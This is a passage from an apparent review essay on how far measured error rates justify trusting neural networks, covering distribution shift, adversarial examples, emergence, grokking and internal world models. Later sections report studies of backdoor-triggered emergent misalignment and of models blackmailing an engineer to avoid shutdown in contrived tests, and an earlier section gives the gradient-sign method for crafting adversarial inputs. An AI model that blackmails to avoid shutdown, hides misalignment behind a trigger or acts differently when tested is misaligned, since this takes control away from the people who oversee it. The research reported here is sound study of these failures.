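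Chen and colleagues propose training detectors on answers labelled as right or wrong. These detectors can learn to recognise consistent falsehoods, but Farquhar and colleagues' comparison shows that they may do badly on unfamiliar questions. Chen and colleagues also propose testing uncertainty scores through conformal prediction, because a model that is confident in falsehoods should need larger sets of answers to reach the same coverage. This holds only if the model is confident in enough falsehoods. If the target is 90% coverage, a chatbot that consistently gives false answers to 5% of questions can meet it with small sets that omit the right answer to every one of those questions. Sets built from sampled answers also cannot contain a right answer that was never sampled.

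### What a user learns about one answer

High semantic entropy means that another attempt might well have produced a different answer, which is a good reason not to rely on the one the model gave. Strong disagreement in an ensemble is a similar warning, because the prediction depends on the random weights from which training began. Zero entropy means that the model would probably give the same answer again, and agreement in an ensemble means only that retraining on the same data would probably give the same result.

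A Bayesian method does give a probability for the individual case, but that probability is only as good as the prior and the approximation used to compute it. A narrow interval from Edeling and Coveney's concrete network shows that the prediction barely changes when the weights move a little in three directions. A network with very different weights might fit the same data and predict something else.

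The 90% in conformal prediction is an average over all new cases, so the chance that a particular set contains the right answer can be higher or lower. Suppose a classifier with three labels handles 1,000 new cases, giving a single label in 600 of them and all three labels in the other 400. The 400 sets with all three labels always contain the right answer, so if 900 sets contain it overall, only 500 of the 600 single labels are right. A single label from this system is therefore right about 83% of the time.

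## Do measured error rates hold for unfamiliar and adversarial inputs?

A measured error rate holds only for later cases from the same source, and so does the guarantee of conformal prediction. But hospitals buy new scanners, users bring up new subjects, and some people deliberately search for inputs that make a network fail. A system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Some philosophers argue from failures on unfamiliar inputs that counting errors is the wrong way to decide whether to believe a network's output.

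### Confidence under distribution shift

A fall in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs would do less harm if the model's confidence also fell, because users would know when to be careful. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether confidence falls with accuracy in image classifiers. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, then tested them on copies of the test images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths.

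Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions got stronger, whichever method the researchers used to estimate uncertainty. On a quarter of the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error (ECE) was at least 29% for an uncorrected network. Temperature scaling reduced this figure to 18%, and an ensemble of ten networks reduced it to 11%. But for a network that predicted ad clicks, temperature scaling raised the median ECE on shifted data from 9.7% to 11.3%.

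Ensembles did best overall but still failed on a harder problem. The researchers trained classifiers to identify ten kinds of bacteria from their DNA with about 80% accuracy, then added DNA from 60 other kinds to the test. Even for the ensemble, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right. The classifiers had no label for the other 60 kinds, so any answer about them had to be wrong, and the exact figure depends on how much of their DNA was in the test. But a network that recognised unfamiliar DNA would have given those answers low confidence.

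Language models have similar problems. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that, under distribution shift, models trained by direct preference optimisation were overconfident and temperature scaling corrected this only partly. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a way of training models to give calibrated confidence on mathematics. The training also improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, but noticeable gaps remained. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one correction worked well on familiar data but did worse than the raw token probabilities when it was fitted to one set of mathematics problems and used on another. A different version of the method, fitted to some languages and tested on others, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the token probabilities.

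Researchers still test models on distorted images. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a training method that had a lower ECE than most rival methods at every distortion strength. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reviews recent work on models that take both images and text, and concludes that distortions can substantially affect them too. Newer methods have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Many of these tests used fairly small open models, and the effect may be larger or smaller in the strongest commercial ones.

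### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Breiman's 32 networks had about the same test error but gave different pictures of the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that networks with similar test error can also differ in their accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. They trained one network design on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. On the standard test, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the standard test did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated copies.

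D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because the training data and the test do not determine which of many equally good solutions training will find. The resulting fault can differ from one training run to the next. A more familiar problem is a misleading clue in the data, which we would expect any accurate network trained on that data to learn. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions.

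A larger network, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, reached 86.2% accuracy on the standard test and did better on every distortion reported. But across 30 versions of it, accuracy still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with 0.1 on the standard test.

The same thing happened with ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease. Two of them had almost identical calibration on the four types of camera used in training, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. The researchers had only 287 images from the fifth camera, though a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation among the ten networks. They found weaker signs of a similar effect across skin types in a network that classifies skin conditions. A hospital that tests a network on a new camera would therefore need to repeat the test after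 the developer retrains the network, even if its standard score has not changed.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make a network get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such inputs exist with simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. If we change every pixel by a small amount ε, each in the direction that lowers the score, the total change is:

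change in score = ε × average size of a weight × number of pixels

Suppose a linear model scores an image with 10,000 pixels, using weights of size 0.05 and brightness measured from 0 to 1. Changing each pixel by 0.01 is hard to see, but it lowers the score by 5 if every change is in the direction that reduces the score. If the score decides between two classes and the right one had a probability of 95%, that probability falls to 11%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.05, so tests on randomly noisy images can miss this weakness.

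Networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work. They calculated how the loss would respond to each pixel, then moved every pixel by ε in the direction that raised it:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image)

In the best-known example, an imperceptible change to an image of a panda led a network to label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The researchers also tested a network that got only about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits wrong. When they changed the digits more than they had the panda image, but still left them readable, the network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

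Training on altered images as well as ordinary ones cut the error rate on altered digits to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. Training on random noise hardly helped, as the arithmetic would suggest. Many altered images also fooled networks other than the one used to make them, so a second network may be a poor check on the first. For example, the original network misclassified 40.9% of the images made to fool the network trained on altered images.

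The error rates of 1% and 89.4% are both correct, but for different inputs. An attacker can choose an input after studying the network, so a sample of ordinary inputs is not exchangeable with the inputs used in future attacks.

### Do these errors come from real patterns?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks make adversarial errors because they use real patterns in the data that people cannot see. In their terms, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst small change an attacker is allowed to make. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will use any pattern that helps, including ones that are not robust.

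In an experiment from "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly until a network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the photographs would look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

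One objection, examined in *Robust Feature Leakage*, is that the alterations might have added faint traces of features that people can see. A second version of the experiment controls for this by giving every class its own fixed wrong label, such as "cat" for all dogs. A network that learned from what people see would then call normal dogs cats and score close to zero. The network trained on these labels still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned mostly from something else.

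What the network learned is less clear. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it also did well on normal test images. Wallace concludes that the result from Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of learning from another model's errors. A wrong label can carry some of what that model learned, for instance that a particular dog looks a little like a cat. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not reflect any property of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist alongside ones that do. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are useful enough to count as real features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another explanation, superposition,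 in which a network represents more features than it has units.

The experiments still make it hard to dismiss all adversarial errors as noise. If fragile patterns predict labels well, we should expect a fitted statistical model to use them, which supports the claim about how neural networks are built. But a pattern that works on average gives little reason to trust a particular answer if an attacker can reverse the pattern or a new camera can remove it.

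### Strange errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys used errors like these against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right. He imagined a man called Roger who is almost always right about whether a picture shows a cube but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. One such answer would make us doubt that Roger knows what a cube is, even though it barely affects his score. Humphreys called these mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors" (quoted in Durán, 2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*).

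Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) apply the argument to medicine. Suppose an oncologist is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI system in 990, and they disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the system's lower error rate does not by itself make its answer better justified, because the system may make what they call strange errors. A strange error is caused by something in the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant, and it would seem wildly wrong to people who knew the right answer. Such errors can occur without an attacker. ImageNet-A, for example, is a set of unaltered photographs chosen because networks get them badly wrong.

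An error rate counts every wrong answer equally, so it does not show what the mistakes are like. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think we can usually overlook this when judging people, since we make similar mistakes ourselves and know roughly what to expect. A person who misidentifies an elephant might call it a hippopotamus, but a network's second-ranked label could be "cube".

Their chemotherapy example does not fit this definition well, because it has only two possible answers, and they acknowledge that radical errors may be impossible in such a case. The argument works better for a system that chooses among hundreds of diagnoses and mistakes a brain tumour for meningitis. Networks are also not completely alien to people. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels networks had given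 to many nonsensical images. But this is far from being able to predict a network's errors.

### Weighting errors by severity

A statistician could reply that we should weight errors by the harm they do. If a system chooses from a fixed list of diagnoses, we can assign a score for harm to every combination of the true diagnosis and the system's diagnosis, including mistakes that nobody expects.

Suppose an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm and a strange one does 50. The oncologist makes ordinary errors in 5% of cases, for an average harm of 0.05 per case. The system makes them in 1%, for an average of 0.01. If the system made no strange errors in 1,000 test cases, its true rate of strange errors could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Those errors could add as much as 0.15 per case, making the system about three times as harmful as the oncologist. After 10,000 cases without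 a strange error, the limit falls to about 0.03% and the added harm to 0.015. The system would then do at most about half as much harm as the oncologist.

Weighting errors by severity in a large enough test largely answers Humphreys's objection for cases like those tested. This method is harder to apply to a chatbot because nobody can list every possible answer. It also fails if conditions change, since strange errors may be much more common on a new scanner than in the 10,000 test cases.

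Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider a stricter rule, based on a suggestion by Humphreys, that would allow only systems whose answers always fall within a set distance of the truth. They point out that no finite test can show that a system meets this rule, and that the rule might exclude systems that are more accurate overall.

Durán defends reliabilism differently, by accepting that a record of right answers is not enough by itself to show that a system is reliable. Other evidence includes how developers built the system, whether its concepts are scientifically sound, and how well it has stood up to outside scrutiny. On this view, a serious error means that one of these indicators was inadequate, incorrect or missing. In one of Durán's cases, a system wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because it had counted medicines prescribed for her pets. The defence explains this error only in hindsight,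 because nobody had thought of the missing check.

Buckner hopes for a theory that would help us anticipate such failures by separating real patterns that people can't see from artefacts, which are products of the method, like lens flare in a photograph. *The strangest error*, a blog post, argues that this would require solving Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", which means green until some future date and blue afterwards. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, yet they imply different colours for later emeralds. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks are a practical version of this problem, since their standard scores gave no reason to choose among them. But tests on pixelated images could still distinguish them. We can likewise test whether a network works with a particular camera without predicting every strange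 error.

### When nobody knows the shift in advance

Statistics still applies to the failures described here, because distribution shift is a statistical concept. If a hospital knows how its patients will differ from the test sample, it can reweight the results, and if it has labelled cases from the new setting, it can measure the error rate directly. Without either, it would have to predict the shift. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that researchers have methods for this, but have proved them to work only under simplified conditions.

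Adversarial training has a similar limit. It replaces the ordinary loss with a worst-case version:

worst-case loss = average over cases of the highest loss that any allowed change can cause

We can estimate a model's error rate on adversarial inputs from a sample, like any other average, but only after deciding which changes to the inputs to allow. Protection against one set of changes may not extend to others. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested several models that connect images with text, including versions of CLIP hardened against attack. The hardened versions could be more vulnerable to difficult natural images.

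If we know how common unfamiliar cases will be, we can still set a limit on the error rate without knowing what they will look like. Suppose a hospital's network makes errors on 2% of familiar scans, and a tenth of next year's scans will come from new machines. Even if the network gets every one of those wrong, its overall error rate will be about 0.9 × 2% + 10% = 11.8%. The hospital can estimate that tenth because it knows which machines are new. It can't do the same for cases that are unfamiliar in a way nobody has noticed, or for an attack, where the attacker decides how many adversarial inputs to send.

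## Does emergent behaviour defeat statistical prediction?

A measured error rate applies only to the network tested, even if the inputs stay the same. Developers keep replacing that network with versions that are larger, trained for longer or fine-tuned on new data. If each new version behaved much like the last, they could forecast its errors from earlier results. Researchers call behaviour emergent when such forecasts fail.

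The term "emergent behaviour" covers three kinds of surprise. A large model can have an ability that smaller ones showed no sign of. A network can improve suddenly during training, long after it seemed to have stopped learning. And fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks.

### Abilities that appear with scale

The average loss of a language model falls so regularly as size and computation increase that developers can forecast it. Accuracy on particular tasks changes less regularly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Accuracy typically stays near chance as models grow, then rises well above it.

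One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another is Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. But PaLM, a later model with a broadly similar design, beat chance once Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion weights. Extrapolating from the earlier results would therefore have given the wrong forecast.

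The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. On the MMLU exam, Gopher needed 280 billion weights to do much better than chance, while Chinchilla needed only 70 billion with a similar amount of training computation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that if developers had trained only large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, and we could not call any ability emergent in this sense.

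### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of a right answer = p¹⁰

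As p rises from 80% to 95% to 99%, the chance of a right answer rises from 11% to 60% to 90%. A 15-point gain in per-token accuracy, from 80% to 95%, becomes a 49-point gain in the score. At 50% per token, the chance of a right answer is 0.1%, so the model would probably score zero on a 200-question test and seem to have no ability.

A score that gives credit for each correct token would show steady progress instead. Quanta Magazine reports that when the researchers scored addition this way, larger models got more of the digits right, with no sudden jump. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

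Short answers can produce jumps too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a general case in which a model has a continuous underlying score on each question, but the test records only whether that score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the average score rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in computation, individual scores vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the threshold is 5. As the average rises from 4 to 5 to 6, the share of questions passed rises from 0.04% to 50% to 99.96%.

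### What better scores leave unexplained

Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual improvement. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss improved with scale even while accuracy was still near chance. But they could not predict from the loss when accuracy would rise. They also pointed out that some jumps occur on classification tasks, where the model does not have to get every token of a long answer right.

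Continuous scores do not always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests of partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar benchmark. Two continuous scores, the probability given to the correct answer and the Brier score, improved markedly only after the training loss fell below a certain level, as accuracy did. Linking the jump to training loss makes forecasting easier in one respect, because developers can predict the loss of a larger model, but they can locate the threshold only by testing models that have already passed it.

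Forecasts can succeed when researchers choose a suitable score. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI's researchers forecast the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. They averaged the logarithm of the pass rate, which changed smoothly with scale.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that multiple-choice accuracy is harder to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose that as a model grows, the probability it gives to the right option rises from 10% to 20%, while the probability it gives to one wrong option rises from 5% to 30%, with the rest going to other text. The loss on the right option has fallen, but the model now chooses the wrong one. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting how the probabilities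 of the wrong options will change as well.

Chance in training also complicates prediction. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on small models that learned addition and differed only in their random seeds. When the researchers tested the models on numbers of a different length from those in training, the results fell into two clusters, even with a continuous score.

This kind of split can make a gradual trend look like a jump. Suppose 20% of training runs succeed at a small size and 80% at a large size. If researchers train one model of each size, there is a 64% chance that the small one fails and the large one succeeds. The ability would seem to have appeared suddenly, although the success rate may have risen steadily between the two sizes. Training many models of each size would reveal the trend, but researchers can rarely afford to do that with the largest models.

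*Agentic Large Language Models* describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. On the evidence so far, many forecasts failed because they tracked the wrong quantity, such as an all-or-nothing score or the result of a single run. Statistical methods can predict much more from continuous scores and repeated runs. But there is no general rule for choosing the right score before an ability appears, and results on MMLU and C-Eval suggest some thresholds are real.

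### Sudden changes during training

In grokking, a network reaches 100% accuracy on its training data while still failing on new cases. After many more passes through the same data, its accuracy on new cases quickly rises to nearly 100%.

The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training and the rest for testing. The network had memorised the training sums after about 1,400 passes through them, but its test loss fell sharply only after about 9,400.

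The researchers then worked out how the finished network added. It represents each number as an angle on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network doesn't add the angles directly. It computes the sine and cosine of each one and combines them using identities such as:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

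It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The score is 1 for the right answer, but on a circle with 113 positions it is 0.998 for the answers on either side. The network therefore combines several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

Because they knew this circuit, Nanda and colleagues could measure its growth. At different points in training, they removed the circuit's contribution from the network's output and recalculated the loss on the training sums. Early on, this made little difference because the network relied on memorised answers. The difference then grew steadily, thousands of passes before the test results improved. Those results improved sharply when a penalty on large weights led training to remove the memorised answers.

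The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore came from gradual changes inside the network. But this method could not have predicted the jump, because the researchers had to reverse-engineer a trained network to find out what to measure.

Others describe grokking as a phase transition, an abrupt change of state caused by a small change in conditions, as when water freezes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) compares sudden changes in very small models with the abilities that appeared in GPT-3. The comparison is suggestive, but similar curves can have different causes, and a theory of phase transitions should also predict when they happen.

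Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested one such prediction by training 500 networks to add modulo 53. The prediction was that the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in its free energy, a quantity from singular learning theory that combines loss with complexity. The trend was in the expected direction, but the fit was weak. A second test on another type of small network was inconclusive because the trend reversed when Lakkapragada used a different method to detect the transitions.

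Of the 500 networks, 168 grokked. That is 34%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, so an ordinary sample is enough to predict how often networks trained this way will grok, though not which ones. The test error was also accurate at every stage, because a network that had only memorised its sums did fail on new ones. But a high test error did not rule out improvement with further training.

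### Broad behaviour from narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer did not mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Some said that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

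To find out what caused the change, they trained other models on secure code, and the change did not appear. It also did not appear when they trained models on the same insecure code in examples where the user requested it for a computer security class. So the flaws alone could not explain the result. It also mattered whether the context made the flawed code deceptive or helpful.

In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the phrase was present. Tests without the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

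One explanation is that a base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning makes some of them more likely than others. Suppose writers are either honest or malicious, and the model starts with a 1% probability that the writer is malicious. An honest writer leaves an unmentioned flaw in 5% of programs and a malicious one in 80%. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a malicious writer rises to 14% after one flawed program and 72% after two. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of writer would supply it and the probability would stay at 1%, which would explain why the security class made a difference. The example shows how a statistical model could generalise so broadly from code, although fine-tuning does not literally carry out this calculation.

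Later experiments offer some support for the idea that fine-tuning selects from tendencies that earlier training made more or less likely. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters that strongly affected whether a model showed emergent misalignment. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values.

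However, a behaviour can be difficult to trace to particular training examples. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. Much of the fine-tuning data came from another model, the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, using answers from a different teacher removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts did not. The researchers still do not know which features of the remaining data carried the traits over. Counting the visibly bad examples in a training set is therefore a poor way to predict how a model will behave.

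### When good behaviour carries over

Training on good behaviour can also have broad effects. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models in fictional situations where the model could pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

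Training the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. Training it instead on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

They got an equally large improvement from much less data of a very different kind. This dataset had only 3 million tokens, while the largest set of test-like situations had 85 million. In the smaller dataset, users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them in ordinary conversations, whereas in the tests the model itself had to act using tools. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

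Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. In one experiment it reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. One piece of evidence for this is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

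OpenAI has reported similar results for reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic situations and found improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic and writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads interpretability research at Anthropic, the company that also produced *Teaching Claude Why*. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best and also found that others transferred badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like those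 in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

Sonnet 4.5's near-zero rate was therefore accurate for situations like those in the test, but it did not measure how the model behaves elsewhere. Training on such situations makes the test less representative of everything else the model will do. Similarly, testing Betley and colleagues' model only on programming would have revealed its insecure code but not its answers about ruling the world. Once the researchers asked other questions, they could estimate the rate of misaligned answers by ordinary sampling.

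Statistics is less useful for deciding which other questions to ask. Training on insecure code changed a model's answers about world domination, while training on thousands of ethical dilemmas had only a small effect on answers to very similar dilemmas. No existing theory would have predicted both results. Some researchers are trying to develop such a theory. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, but researchers must still name the trait they want to measure.

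## What does the inside of a network show that statistics does not?

Studying how a network computes its answers is one way to anticipate its behaviour on untested questions. Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network does modular addition, but that one small task was all their network did. Researchers first disagreed about whether language models contain anything more than a very long list of correlations between words.

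### Surface patterns or a model of the world

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that a language model strings together pieces of text according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning", because its training data contain only the form of language. A language model can connect the word "cup" only to other words, while a person can also connect it to cups. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, describe the practical worry behind such arguments, which is that a network that relies on "surface statistics" may fail when the correlations change.

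Both sides can accept that training fits the network to predict text. A network can lower its loss by storing correlations or by representing whatever produced the text, and the loss alone doesn't show which it has done.

Li and colleagues tested this with Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs enclosed in a line. They trained a small network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, such as C5 or E3, and never a board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

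They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network using probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. The best probe misjudged whether a square was empty, black or white 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network.

A probe can also pick up information the network never uses. The researchers therefore altered the internal activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, which could not have been in the network's training data.

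Simple linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports a simple form in the same network, found by labeling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. A failed search may therefore mean only that researchers looked for the wrong thing. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

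These results refute the claim that training on sequences can produce only surface statistics. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because chatbots deal with subjects such as medicine and law, which have nothing comparable to Othello's 64 squares and exact rules.

### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the turns the networks predicted were possible, but the researchers argued that this is a weak test. In a simple game, players might drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

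Their stricter test uses pairs of routes that end at the same intersection. The same series of turns are possible after either route, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. Another test checks whether the network distinguishes between different intersections. By these measures, the networks were very far from recovering the street map. When the researchers drew the map implied by the networks' routes, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers forced detours.

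Vafa also co-wrote *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which describes a similar test on planets. A network predicted their paths accurately. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the force acting on a planet. This should have been easy if it had already learned Newton's mechanics, but the forces it produced followed a nonsensical law. Someone who knows nothing about gravity can predict where a planet will go next from the shape of its orbit, but would need the law of gravity to work out what happens if a second star passes by. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the failure persisted with as many as 20 billion tokens of training data, and the reason was unclear.

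The taxi result now has a different explanation, at least for one of the networks. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network trained on random routes and found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the network's internal activity at least 90% of the time. They also edited the location encoded in that activity to see whether the network's next turn changed to suit the new location. For 94% of the intersections tested, the turn did so in more than half of the trials.

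The network sometimes failed to track the taxi's location. Its representations of thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the correct one weakens, the network can produce a turn that is legal only at another. In one test, 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn. The signal was especially weak when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of positions in rides like those used for training, but 5.4% of positions in the test. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection cut the share of rides with an illegal turn to 2.7%.

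Vafa and colleagues' conclusion is better supported for two other networks, which were trained on shortest or near-shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections in those networks.

The networks' routes alone could not show whether a network had a bad map or was using a good one badly, and the two problems may need different remedies. A network that loses track of its location might need only more long rides in its training data. A statistician could also have found the weakness by sorting errors by the length of the ride and the distance left, but would first have needed a reason to record both.

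### Predicting errors from the training objective

We can sometimes predict where a network will make errors without looking inside it. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. One task was decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, a procedure that is the same whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one.

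A model that decodes imperfectly has to combine the evidence in the cipher with how likely each word is in that position. Suppose the evidence favours the right word over a rival by 3 to 1, but the rival is ten times as common there. The combined odds favour the rival by 10 to 3, so the model will probably get the word wrong.

In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy and colleagues tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It was much more accurate than earlier models on many tasks, but it still did better, and needed less reasoning, when the answer was probable text. Both models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because it uses the claim about how the models were built to predict which questions will cause trouble.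 Average accuracy over all ciphers would have hidden the difference.

### How a familiar name leads to a false answer

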